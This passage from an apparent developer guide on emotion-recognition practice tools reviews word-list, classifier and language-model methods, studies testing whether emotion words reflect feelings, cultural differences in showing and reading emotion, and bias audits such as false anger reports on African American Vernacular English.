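**Habitual pitch and loudness.** Some people talk loudly or at a high pitch all the time. The usual correction subtracts the speaker's own average and divides by her own usual variation:

adjusted pitch = (pitch now − usual pitch) / usual variation

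If Joan usually speaks at 200 hertz with a standard deviation of 20 hertz, a phrase at 230 hertz scores 1.5, a noticeable rise. For a colleague who usually speaks at 230 hertz, the same phrase scores 0. Correcting for each speaker's usual pitch also stops a tool from treating the typical difference in pitch between men and women as a difference in emotion, though it doesn't remove every gap between groups of speakers.

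Lertpetchpun and colleagues gave a model a numerical summary of who is speaking so that it could make this correction itself, but the average CCC for arousal, valence and dominance fell from 0.659 to 0.636. About 80% of their data came from 26% of the speakers, so the model probably learned the habits of a few frequent podcasters. A practice tool can more easily make the correction by measuring Joan's usual pitch in her earlier answers. It should use several answers from different days, so that one tense session doesn't set the norm.

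## Estimating emotion from word choice

Because so much "voice analysis" depends on the words, a developer may decide to leave out the sound and judge only the transcript. Text takes little computing power to process, and the learner can check it line by line. Its legal position also differs from that of faces and voices, since the EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. But in a transcript, it is hard to separate what the learner talked about from how they talked about it.

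Suppose the interviewer asks how she reacted when the doctor dismissed her query. She answers, "I wasn't angry. He said, 'This is a ridiculous waste of my time,' which was lovely to hear at the end of a long shift." A human listener would notice that she denies having been angry, that the complaint is the doctor's and that "lovely" is ironic. The listener would probably find her wry or slightly bitter, depending on her tone. Software can process her answer in three main ways, each prone to different mistakes.

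### Counting words from a list

The oldest method looks up each word in a dictionary that sorts words into categories. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that many psychologists use, reports the percentage of a text's words in each category. Its emotion categories are positive and negative, with subcategories of negative emotion for anxiety, anger and sadness. The NRC Word–Emotion Association Lexicon has roughly 14,000 English words that crowd workers linked to eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive or negative sentiment. *FACET* (2026), which estimates personality from people's life stories, used the NRC list in the usual way, counting the words in each category and dividing by the length of the transcript.

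Suppose a list counts "angry", "ridiculous" and "waste" as negative and "lovely" as positive. Joan's remark then scores 12% negative (3 of 25 words) and 4% positive (1 of 25). The list is wrong about all four words, because Joan denied being angry, the doctor supplied "ridiculous" and "waste", and "lovely" meant the opposite. Yet the overall result, mostly negative, is close to what a listener might say. A developer who checks only that result would conclude that the list works, but if it also includes "upset" and "afraid", a learner who says "I was never angry, upset or afraid" would score 43% negative.

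Software can handle simple negation by skipping emotion words that follow "not" or "never". Quoted speech is harder because the software must detect where the quotation starts and ends, and a speech recogniser may leave out the quotation marks.

Many emotion words also have other meanings. Sun, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, give the example "it was a great disaster", where a word list would count "great" as positive. They cite a check in which three people read 1,000 uses of LIWC's emotion words in their original sentences and judged that about 30% did not carry the intended emotion. Automatically removing ambiguous words from the list reduced those errors by about 23%.

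In a short text, a single word can also change the score noticeably. Each word in Joan's 240-word answer counts for about 0.4 percentage points, so an extra "great" or two in the next practice attempt could look like a change of mood.

### Classifiers trained on labelled text

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, and it judges a whole sentence instead of adding up words. A well-known training collection for emotion is GoEmotions, which Google researchers published in 2020. Raters read comments from the discussion site Reddit and marked the emotions they thought the writer was expressing, choosing one or more of 27 emotions, such as annoyance, disappointment and gratitude, or neutral. Three people rated each comment, and two more rated it if no two of the first three agreed on any emotion. Because the labels record readers' impressions, a classifier trained on them estimates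 how strangers would interpret a written comment.

Such a classifier can learn that "wasn't angry" differs from "angry". For Joan's remark it would probably output "annoyance", which is a reasonable guess at a listener's impression but may be based entirely on the doctor's words. A developer can test this by keeping the complaint and changing Joan's attitude to it: "He said, 'This is a ridiculous waste of my time,' and I could see why, because he had been up all night." If the output is still "annoyance", the classifier is scoring the doctor's emotion instead of Joan's.

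Interview language also differs from Reddit comments. A candidate who says "we had a very frank discussion" is describing an argument, but few angry comments in a Reddit collection will be worded that way. A classifier trained on blunter writing will probably rate the sentence neutral, so a developer should label some transcripts of real practice answers and test the classifier on them.

### Asking a language model about the transcript

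A developer can also give the transcript to a general language model and ask what emotion the speaker seems to express. Wu and colleagues find in their survey that systems built on such models now perform about as well as specialised emotion models.

A current model would probably detect the denial, the quotation and the irony in Joan's remark. A typical answer might be, "She was frustrated with the doctor, although she says otherwise." The model has no way to verify this. It names an emotion because the prompt requires one, and it contradicts Joan, the only person who could report what she felt. It also treats a remark about a past evening as evidence of her present state. Joan may find the episode funny now, and the transcript doesn't show whether she said "lovely" with a laugh or through gritted teeth.

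Asking a model what impression the words give, instead of what the writer feels, prevents some of these errors, as it does with human raters. Since interviewers will differ in their impressions, the developer can ask the model to give a probability for each of several impressions, then check whether those probabilities resemble the distribution of people's answers.

In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GoEmotions texts whose raters disagreed. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, to write out a probability for each label. They then compared these probabilities with the raters' votes using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two match exactly and 1 when they have no label in common.

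Four of the ten raters labelled Joan's earlier 12-second clip "irritated", three "determined", two "nervous" and one "neutral". By this measure, a model that gives "irritated" 100% has a distance of about 0.63 from those votes. A model that gives "irritated" 50%, "determined" 20%, "nervous" 20% and "neutral" 10% has a distance of about 0.11. Both models get the same ordinary accuracy score on this clip, because both rank "irritated" first.

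| Version of the model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Distance from the raters' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no extra training | 36.1% | 0.345 | 0.681 |
| Trained on the most common label | 59.5% | 0.591 | 0.542 |
| Trained on the raters' votes, with more weight on disputed texts | 60.0% | 0.589 | 0.465 |

Training on the votes gave about the same accuracy as training on the most common label, and it brought the model's predictions closer to how the raters split. The extra weight on disputed texts probably did not cause the improvement, because a version without it came closer still, at 0.449, though that is still far from a match.

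The prompt-only result matters most to tool builders, since prompting is the cheapest way to build a tool. It probably understates what a good current model can do, because the model was small and the texts were unusually hard. The researchers say the collection includes deliberately ambiguous samples with at least five ratings each, and in GoEmotions a fifth rating usually means that the first three raters disagreed. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that the probabilities a model writes out, without training for this task, match how an audience would divide. Comparing them with ten raters' votes on 100 learner remarks would show how far off they are.

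### Whether emotion words track how people feel

At best, all of these methods estimate how a remark comes across. But word counts have long been used to measure how people feel, and researchers have tested that use directly.

Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. Each study lasted between 6 and 14 days, according to the data deposit. The researchers then counted the emotion words in participants' Facebook posts. These counts neither predicted how people said they felt nor were predicted by it. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did consistently predict the writers' feelings, so the posts contained information that the word counts missed.

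More data would not have fixed the method. When Kross and colleagues simulated much larger samples, the links between emotion words and mood became statistically significant, but in three of the six models they went in the wrong direction. A company with millions of messages could therefore get a highly significant result that is wrong.

Speech might differ from posts, since people choose what to post but talk all day. Sun and colleagues gave students at Washington University in St. Louis small recorders that switched on for 30 seconds every nine and a half minutes. Four times a day, the students rated the positive and negative emotion they had felt in the previous hour. Research assistants transcribed the students' speech, and a separate group listened to the recordings and rated how the speakers seemed to feel. The main analysis covered 1,579 reports from 185 students, with an average of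 about 177 words of speech per report, somewhat less than Joan's 240-word answer.

In this analysis, students used no more positive words than usual when they felt better than usual. On a scale that works roughly like a correlation, the link between word choice and feeling was 0.00 for positive emotion and 0.01 for negative emotion. The study was large enough to detect a link of about 0.12, so the true one is probably too weak to be useful for feedback. Cheerful students also used no more positive words than gloomy ones. The listeners did better, with 0.37 for positive and 0.16 for negative emotion. They heard only three to three and a half minutes of sound per hour, but that included tone of voice and other people's reactions.

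A much larger study seems to contradict this. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (August 2026) collected 12,285 voice recordings from 934 students in Texas, with a self-report just before each one. They trained models on some students and tested them on others. One set of models used a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. The table gives the rank correlations between the models' estimates and the self-reports.

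| Information given to the model | Contentment | Sadness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| LIWC word categories | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Embeddings from a pretrained speech model | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Pitch, loudness and similar measurements | 0.15 | no usable estimate | 0.11 |
| Everything together | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Here the word list did nearly as well as the language model, probably because the instruction asked students to describe their situation and their "current thoughts and feelings". People who have just rated their contentment and are then asked about their feelings will often say how they feel. When Koch and colleagues hid 68 common emotion descriptions, such as "happy" and "angry", the word-list correlations fell by 0.05 to 0.07 and the embedding correlations by 0.02 to 0.04. So the models didn't rely only on explicit statements,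 but the students were still describing their own lives. The word-list models also learned a separate weight for each of 99 word categories, which is a better use of LIWC than taking only its positive and negative scores.

An interview answer is more like the speech in the St. Louis study, because nobody has asked Joan how she feels now and she has reasons not to say. Even the better figures are modest for judging a single person. A correlation of 0.36 would put roughly 62% of learners in the correct half for contentment, compared with about 60% for facial expressions. The Texas study also tested its models only on how well they compared strangers, so it doesn't show whether they could detect that one learner was more relaxed on Tuesday than on Monday, which is what a coaching tool is usually meant to report.

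Pooling a person's text over a longer period improves the estimate only a little. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (2022) cites earlier work that found low to moderate correlations between emotion estimated from a person's accumulated posts and their scores on emotion questionnaires.

### What changes when the text comes from speech

The St. Louis team typed out its recordings by hand and had a second person check most of them, which took two years. A practice tool has to rely on automatic transcription. If the recogniser gets 95% of words right, Joan's answer will contain about 12 errors. Most won't matter, but if "wasn't" becomes "was", her denial becomes an admission, and all three methods will report anger, correctly given the transcript. Errors are also more common for some speakers. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) notes that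 Zoom's captions are significantly worse for African American Vernacular English.

Koch and colleagues used automatic transcripts and still found a link between word choice and feelings, so ordinary transcription errors do not remove the link on average. But each learner gets feedback on one transcript, so the tool should show it to her and let her correct it before commenting on her wording. The developer should also check about 50 transcripts against the recordings and count errors in negatives separately, because an overall error rate counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the".

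Speech has no quotation marks, so a transcript may not show which words are quoted. If the recogniser writes "he said this is a ridiculous waste of my time which was lovely to hear", a reader can still work out that the complaint is the doctor's. This is harder if the learner acts out a conversation without "he said" and "I said", as people often do. Tools that split an answer into single sentences before scoring them make the problem worse, because "This is a ridiculous waste of my time" then looks like Joan's opinion of the interview.

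Listeners can tell partly from Joan's voice that her "lovely" is ironic. Sun and colleagues suggest that people who can use intonation and volume need emotion words less, which might explain why their listeners did better than the word counts. So a learner can sound furious while using neutral words, and a tool that has only the transcript will miss her anger.

**Filler words.** Some speech recognisers silently drop "um" and repeated words, which makes a transcript easier to read but useless for counting fillers. Other fillers, such as "like" and "pretty", can be miscounted as emotion words. Sun and colleagues cite a 2011 study that removed such words from LIWC's emotion lists and found that the remaining words were more closely linked to distress and depression. If Joan had said "which was, like, lovely to hear", a program using a list that includes "like" as positive would have counted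 two positive words instead of one.

People have to talk about unpleasant things at work, and the words for those things stay the same whatever the speaker feels. In the Texas study, health words such as "sick" and "medication" predicted low energy, which makes sense for students describing their day. But a model trained on those students would tend to rate Joan, a pharmacist, as tired because she says "medication" all the time in her job. A hospice nurse practising how to speak to a bereaved family would have the same problem with "death" and "loss", however calm and kind she was.

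A developer can test whether a tool mistakes a text's topic for the writer's emotion by giving it plain factual accounts of bad events from the learners' own work, such as an incident report about a patient's fall. If the tool detects sadness, fear or anger, it is responding to the topic. Another test is to compare the labels that several learners' answers to the same question receive. If nearly all the answers to a question about a mistake the learner made are labelled "sad", the label reflects the question, and the tool should not present it as feedback on any one learner.

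### What a transcript supports better than an emotion label

A transcript is good evidence of which words the learner used, and sometimes that is what she needs to know. A tool can point out behaviour such as hedging, blaming and interrupting without naming an emotion.

| Behaviour | A workable rule | A case the rule must handle |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | A phrase such as "I think", "maybe" or "kind of" that weakens a claim | "When I think about that day" contains the phrase but isn't a hedge |
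| Blaming | A sentence that makes another person responsible for a bad outcome | "The doctor had prescribed the wrong dose" may be a fact the question asked for |
| Interrupting | The learner starts speaking while the other person is talking, and the other person stops | "Mm-hm" overlaps with the speaker but interrupts nobody |

Hedges are the easiest to count. A word list finds most of them, and a language model can use context to remove false matches. The tool should report a rate instead of a total because longer answers have room for more hedges. Joan's three hedges in 240 words come to 1.25 per 100 words, which she can compare with the rate in her next attempt.

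Identifying blame takes more judgement. Joan repeats the doctor's words without calling him rude, leaving the interviewer to draw that conclusion, and people will disagree about whether that counts as blaming him. A language model can pick out candidate sentences, provided that two people have marked the same 100 or so answers by hand and reached a reasonable kappa. If they can't agree, a count would seem more precise than it is, and it is more honest to highlight the sentence and ask the learner how a listener might take it.

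Detecting interruptions requires timing as well as words. In a recording of two people, the software has to determine who interrupted whom. This is much simpler with a synthetic interviewer, because the tool has an exact record of when it was playing the interviewer's voice. But if the tool mistakes a long pause for the end of an answer, it will start its next question while the learner is still thinking. In that case, it should not count her next sentence as an interruption.

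These counts can also mislead if the tool turns them into a judgement about the person. Retorio, for example, includes hedges in its Confidence score, but a pharmacist who says "I think the dose was too high" may be describing her uncertainty accurately, which is a virtue in her job. Interviewers may still mark candidates down for hedging. A developer can test this by asking raters to judge the same answer with and without the hedges.

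There is some evidence that counting all the words a person says can predict emotion better than counting the emotion words listed in a dictionary. In the St. Louis study, the number of words a student spoke predicted her positive emotion with a coefficient of 0.20, while the number of positive words did not predict it. The students may have talked more because they were happy, or they may have been happy because they had company. Either way, it would be a mistake to tell Joan that a longer answer will make her feel better or seem more cheerful to an interviewer.

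## Accounting for cultural differences in showing and reading emotion

A tool learns to name emotions from recordings labelled by people who may have learned to read faces and voices in a different place from Joan's interviewers. Psychologists spent decades comparing how people in different countries show and read emotion before anyone automated the task, and their results suggest where a tool is likely to go wrong.

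### Display rules

A display rule is a social norm about which emotions to show, to whom and how strongly. In a classic test from the early 1970s, Wallace Friesen had 50 Japanese and American students watch stressful films. The two groups showed a similar range of expressions, but when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students smiled to hide their negative feelings, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. An interviewer is also a high-status stranger, so a tool that counts smiles as happiness could mistake a tense candidate for a happy one.

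Friesen's experiment is one of 21 studies that Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) review in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. In two others, researchers coded the faces of 84 athletes at the end of 2004 Olympic medal matches. The athletes' first reactions to winning or losing were alike in every region. Within a few seconds, athletes from countries that researchers class as collectivist, such as Japan and China, masked their emotions more than athletes from individualist countries such as the United States. A tool that reports the peak of each score would mostly pick up the first reaction, while one that reports an average would mostly pick up what the person chose to show afterwards.

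Gallant and colleagues conclude that spontaneous expressions are largely the same across cultures and differ mainly in strength and frequency, while posed expressions vary more. When 108 students from China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States posed 22 emotions, the researchers counted 104 local variants, such as an open-mouthed pucker for pleasant emotions in India and a lowered head for unpleasant ones in China. A rehearsed interview answer is partly spontaneous and partly posed, so a tool may have to handle both kinds of difference.

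In one reviewed study using FaceReader, 65 Japanese adults produced the textbook expressions more clearly when they copied a photograph than when they responded to a described situation. Their disgusted faces lacked the wrinkled nose that the textbook pattern requires, so practice software that relies on that movement would miss their disgust. Another team filmed 81 eight-year-old boys playing a computer game. The Chinese boys smiled more intensely in a team than alone, but the Dutch boys did not. If adults behave similarly, recording learners alone at a laptop will understate how much some of them smile in company.

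In their webcam study of reactions to short videos, Cowen and colleagues found that facial movements had largely the same meaning in North America, Europe and Japan, but that many expressions were more subtle in Japan. A cut-off for expression strength that suits American faces will therefore miss some expressions on Japanese faces.

Correcting a learner's score by her nationality would still be a mistake. Cowen and colleagues also found large differences between individuals, and Gallant and colleagues criticise studies that treat a nationality, or a label as broad as "East Asian", as one culture.

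### In-group advantage

People tend to read emotion more accurately in members of their own cultural group, which psychologists call the in-group advantage. The standard evidence for this in faces is a meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*. According to *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a page that accompanies Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, the analysis covered 87 articles and over 22,000 people, who chose the expected emotion for just under 80% of posed faces from their own culture and 68% of those from other cultures. Other researchers give the average advantage as 9%, perhaps because they include more than the six posed emotions used for these figures.

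People everywhere did far better than guessing, but even people from the same culture missed about a fifth of the faces posed to be clear. People's advantage in judging their own group was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those living in the same nation. Members of majority groups were also worse at judging minorities than the reverse. Developers who recruit the raters easiest to find will usually get mostly majority-group members, who may misjudge minorities' emotions more often.

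The voice shows a similar pattern. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) pooled 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised many emotions in foreign voices at above-chance rates, but they did better with voices from their own culture. Listeners were less accurate, and this in-group advantage was larger, when the two cultures were further apart on Hofstede's dimensions, which score countries on values such as individualism.

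*Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on how general the effect is. In the experiment, 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese judges watched silent video clips of Dutch and Chinese people and chose from eight emotions. In the posed clips, people showed each emotion as they would to someone they knew. In the spontaneous clips, the same people described events in which they had felt that emotion, which is close to what Joan does when she talks about the doctor.

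Dutch judges were about five percentage points better than Chinese judges at reading posed Dutch faces and two points better at reading posed Chinese faces. Both groups read the posed Chinese faces more accurately than the Dutch ones. For spontaneous clips, the differences were about two points or less. The Dutch judges were somewhat better at this task and the Chinese clips were somewhat easier, but the results don't show that each group had an advantage in reading its own members.

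Cong and colleagues point out that if they had shown only the Dutch clips, the Dutch judges' higher scores would have looked like an in-group advantage. Any test that brings in a second culture should therefore have both groups of viewers judge both groups of speakers. Whether there is an in-group advantage is still an open question, because a 2024 experiment that they cite did find one among Canadians and Chinese, though only for anger and disgust.

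### The dispute over universality

These percentages bear on an older argument about whether certain facial expressions mean the same emotion everywhere. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen tested this with the Fore, a people of Papua New Guinea who had little contact with the West. An experimenter told a short story, for example about a man looking at something that smelled bad, and the listener picked the matching face from two or three photographs. They also asked Fore people to pose expressions, such as the face of someone whose child had died, and Americans identified the emotions accurately. Psychologists widely took the results as proof of six universal expressions.

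The matching task is weak because it supplies the emotion in advance. If the story is about a dangerous animal and the photographs show a frightened face, a smile and a neutral face, a listener who can only tell pleasant from unpleasant will choose correctly every time. The effect is smaller but still present with a list of six emotion words of which only "happiness" is clearly pleasant. The same listener would label every smile correctly and guess among the other five words for the remaining faces, averaging 33%, twice the score for pure guessing. Process of elimination raises scores further, since someone who has already used "anger" and "sadness" will tend to give an unfamiliar face one of the words left over.

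Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, tested how people sort faces by emotion with and without emotion words. Their participants were 54 Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia, and 67 visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each person sorted 36 photographs into piles by feeling. The photographs showed six people posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half of each group sorted without hearing emotion words, and the other half heard the six words in their own language at the start and again after every six photographs.

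When sorting faces without hearing emotion words, the Himba participants grouped smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together, but mixed scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. The Americans also separated the scowls, but put pouting faces with nose-wrinkling ones. Their piles matched the six expected emotions only when they heard the six emotion words. Hearing the words also changed how the Himba participants sorted the faces, but their piles still did not match the six emotions.

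When describing their piles in the free-sorting condition, Americans used an average of 4.5 of the expected emotion words each, and the Himba used 0.8. The Himba more often named an action, such as laughing or looking at something. They may have been identifying what the face was doing without inferring a feeling from it, as Barrett recommends software do.

This is good evidence that people don't automatically divide faces into the six categories. It is weaker evidence about how well the Himba read each other, because the photographs showed African Americans posing the expressions. It also can't show whether the Himba recognised happiness and fear as such, because the smiles were the only pleasant expressions in the set and the fearful faces were the highest in arousal, so sorting by valence and arousal would have produced the same piles. Barrett is one of the researchers, and the study tests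 her theory that people perceive emotions through learned concepts. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, on a people in northern Tanzania, also reports little evidence of universal emotion perception.

In a 2012 experiment, Rachael Jack and her colleagues reconstructed the face that people expect for each emotion. A computer generated moving faces with different combinations of muscle movements, and 15 European and 15 Chinese observers judged which emotion each face showed. The researchers inferred each observer's mental image of an angry face from the movements that appeared most often when that person answered "anger". According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, the Europeans' images relied more on the mouth and the Chinese observers' more on the eyes. The Europeans had a distinct set of movements for each emotion, while the Chinese observers' sets overlapped.

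Because the computer varied the faces, the researchers didn't have to decide beforehand what anger looks like. But the method measures expectations, so it can't show what people's faces do when they are angry. The researchers also kept the six categories, and some of the overlap might disappear if observers could use words that fitted their own distinctions better. They tested only thirty observers. A critic in Discover accepted that the data showed surprising differences but thought the researchers' conclusions were overblown.

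The largest study on the other side, by Cowen and other researchers in 2021, is the one Bownds quotes about expressions at weddings, sporting competitions and other events. It used software to rate faces in millions of online videos. The study is good evidence that people make similar faces on similar occasions, because it was so large and the people filmed weren't posing for psychologists. But people choose what to film and post. The software also applied the same learned labels in every region, so it couldn't have detected when a movement meant something different locally.

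These experiments conflict less than the claims based on them. Viewers from different cultures can usually tell a pleasant expression from an unpleasant one. They agree much less about which unpleasant emotion they are seeing, unless the experimenter gives them words to choose from. For a practice tool used in several countries, the evidence therefore supports labels such as "tense" or "pleasant" better than "disgusted" or "contemptuous".

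### How culture gets into software

The labels in training data depend partly on the raters' cultural background. *Effect of observer's cultural background and masking condition of target face* compares the labels that Western and East Asian raters gave to faces from a machine-learning dataset. The most common label in each group matched for 74.5% of the faces (kappa = 0.70), and the groups disagreed mainly over fear and surprise. Hiring one group instead of the other might therefore change about a quarter of the labels, though some of those changes would also occur between two panels from the same town.

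For the voice, developers often start with English recordings because there are far more of them. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Dániel Halmai and Gábor Gosztolya measured how well this works for Taiwanese Mandarin. They trained WavLM on 104 hours of English podcast clips, then on one to 20 hours of Mandarin recordings that raters had scored in the same way. For comparison, they trained other models on up to 102 hours of Mandarin alone. The table shows the concordance correlation (CCC) with Mandarin listeners' ratings on the test set, for the model trained on all 102 hours of Mandarin and the adapted models that had done best in development.

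| Scale | Mandarin only, 102 hours | English first, then some Mandarin | Mandarin used for adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.554 | 0.548 | 10 hours |
| Valence | 0.271 | 0.274 | 20 hours |
| Dominance | 0.087 | 0.112 | 10 hours |

Arousal carried over easily to Mandarin. The adapted model needed only two hours of Mandarin (974 clips) to match the one trained on 102 hours. Valence took 20 hours (9,747 clips), which means 29,000 to 49,000 ratings with three to five listeners per clip. Speech models probably get much of their valence estimate from the words, and English words don't help with Mandarin, so this result probably doesn't contradict the evidence that people everywhere can tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones.

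The valence scores are low in any case, with a CCC of 0.27 against the 0.6 to 0.7 that systems have reached on English podcasts, so matching the Mandarin model is not much of an achievement. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that the cause is WavLM's largely English pretraining. A supplier who says that a tool "supports" Mandarin should be able to give a separate score for each scale, because a tool can score respectably on arousal while its valence estimates are of little use to a learner.

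General language models can read many languages but may not know how speakers of each language react emotionally. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a test of 1,566 short scenarios in seven languages, 400 of them with a picture. At least five native speakers of each language labelled each scenario with one of 14 emotions. One scene shows white lanterns, which suggest mourning to many East Asian viewers, while people elsewhere may find the scene peaceful or festive. The table gives the share of text-only scenarios in which a model chose the native speakers' label. Random guessing would score about 7%.

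| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 51.5% | 43.1% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 46.6% | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8% | 49.7% | 47.5% | 29.6% |

Dai and colleagues tested 17 models, and none got more than 43% of the Japanese scenarios right. The test was deliberately hard because the researchers had used three language models, including two of those in the table, to select scenarios whose predicted emotion changed with the language. Stronger models have since come out. The gap between languages is more informative than the absolute scores, and English was the best language for each of these three models.

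Prompting a model in the local language did not reliably improve its accuracy. On Japanese scenarios with pictures, the open model Gemma 3 was right 30% of the time with a Japanese prompt and 44% with an English one. An Arabic prompt also did better than the Japanese one, at 39%. Developers who translate the prompt for each market should compare the translated and English versions on labelled examples.

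The models also shared a tendency to name high-arousal emotions too often and calm ones too seldom, which matters for restrained speakers. In the Japanese text they strongly under-reported quiet, unpleasant emotions such as sadness and embarrassment. The scenarios test whether a model can tell what a character feels, not how a speaker comes across, so this doesn't prove that a coaching tool would make the same mistake. But it is a good reason to include quiet speakers in the tool's test recordings.

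### Choosing the audience

Haruka, an invented engineer in Osaka, is practising for a call to say that a delivery will be three weeks late. She lowers her eyes, speaks quietly and evenly, pauses before each answer, and apologises twice without smiling. Ten people from her own company and ten purchasing managers in Chicago watch the recording and choose the word that best describes how she came across. Their answers, also invented, might look like this.

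| Impression | Osaka panel | Chicago panel | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Cold | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Calm | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Nervous | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Osaka panel believes that a person delivering bad news to a customer should hold back emotion, so they take her stillness as respect. Many of the Chicago managers expect visible regret and conclude that she doesn't care. Neither panel has misread the recording, and a better model of her face could not resolve the difference, because both panels saw the same face.

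If a developer pools the 20 ratings, the most common answer is "respectful", so the tool will reassure Haruka before a call in which half her listeners find her cold. If the developer uses only the Chicago labels, the tool may encourage her to be more expressive with everyone, which could leave a worse impression at home. According to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, Western viewers commonly associate broad smiles with competence, while viewers in Eastern cultures may associate them with naivety or incompetence.

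Before the recording, the tool should ask Haruka whom she is preparing to meet, then use reference labels provided by similar people. It should not guess her culture from her face, name or accent, because the impression she makes depends on who is watching as well as on her.

"Americans" is too broad a description of an audience. "Purchasing managers at American firms that buy from Japan" is better, because contact with a culture makes its members' emotions easier to read. A manager with ten years of calls to Osaka may no longer find Haruka cold. The raters should answer in their own language, because a translation of "cold" may not express the same criticism.

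Ten raters per audience are too few to establish a difference. Even if the two audiences didn't differ, a gap as wide as seven against two would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. With 20 raters in each panel and the same proportions, 14 against four, that chance falls below 1%. The developer should also have both panels rate some learners from Chicago. If the Osaka panel calls nearly everybody respectful, its rating of Haruka mostly reflects how that panel rates people in general. Cong and colleagues found similar general differences between judges.

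A language model prompted to "answer as a Chicago purchasing manager" can replace a panel of raters at lower cost, but the developer has to check its answers against a real panel's for each audience. If no raters from the audience are available, the tool can still describe what Haruka did, such as her long pauses and lowered eyes, without claiming what impression she made.

Joan's hospital panel might include a manager from Leeds and a consultant who trained in Lagos. For a mixed audience like this, the tool should show her both sets of labels separately.

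## Testing a system for bias between groups

Even when a tool is designed to predict a chosen audience's impression, it may be wrong about some learners more often than others. The type of error matters as much as the number. A false report of anger prompts a learner to correct something she isn't doing, and if most of these errors fall on learners from one group, the feedback repeats a stereotype about that group.

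An audit compares a system's errors between groups of people. A buyer can run one without seeing inside the system, because the audit needs only recordings, human labels and the system's output.

### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal false anger

Suppose raters label 100 clips from each of two groups of learners, and a tool judges the same clips. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
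|---|---|---|
| Clips in which raters heard anger | 20 | 20 |
| Angry clips that the tool flagged | 8 | 18 |
| Clips without anger | 80 | 80 |
| Clips without anger that the tool flagged | 8 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the tool's anger reports that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate for anger | 10% | 22.5% |

The tool makes 20 errors in each group, so its maker can truthfully advertise equal accuracy. In group A, 12 of the errors are missed anger. In group B, 18 are false anger, and a calm learner is more than twice as likely as one in group A to read that she sounded angry. This pattern arises when a system gives one group higher anger scores for both calm and angry speech. With the same cut-off for both groups, the system then detects more of that group's real anger but also mislabels more of its calm speech as angry.

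Averaging over emotions can hide bias between groups. If a system reports too much anger and too little joy for one group, the two errors can cancel out in an overall score.

### False anger in Los Angeles tweets

In November 2025, Dorn and colleagues found both effects in real data when they compared African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with General American English. AAVE is a variety of English with its own grammar, as in "He ain't got no car" or "She a nurse". General American English is the variety without marked ethnic or regional features that dominates American media.

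The researchers started with 5.8 million tweets posted from Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They removed very short tweets and those with links, which left 2.7 million. A program searched each tweet for features of African American Vernacular English, scored each feature from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores. The researchers then drew 875 tweets, half of them with a high average, and 12 people labelled them for seven emotions.

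Three of the 12 annotators were African American and fluent in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Only these three supplied the reference labels for the AAVE-heavy tweets, because outsiders may misread them. For instance, a White reader may take "You're a fool" as an insult when it is friendly banter. All 12 annotators shared the labelling of the other tweets.

SpanEmo, a popular text classifier, wrongly reported anger in 25% of the anger-free tweets in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE. The table shows this gap alongside the average scores for the four systems that performed best.

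| System | Precision, all tweets | Precision, AAVE tweets | Recall, all tweets | Recall, AAVE tweets | False anger rate on AAVE, relative to General American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 2.3 times |
| RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 2.8 times |
| Latimer-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 2.6 times |

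Judged only by average precision and recall, these systems seem to handle AAVE about as well as other English. GPT-4o-mini's precision was slightly higher on the AAVE tweets.

Suppose a practice tool runs SpanEmo on transcripts from two learners, each of whom makes 40 remarks with no anger in them. At these rates, it would flag 10 remarks as angry for the learner who speaks General American English and 24 for the learner who speaks AAVE. The second learner would read that she sounded angry in most of her calm remarks, and the obvious way to stop the warnings would be to give up her dialect.

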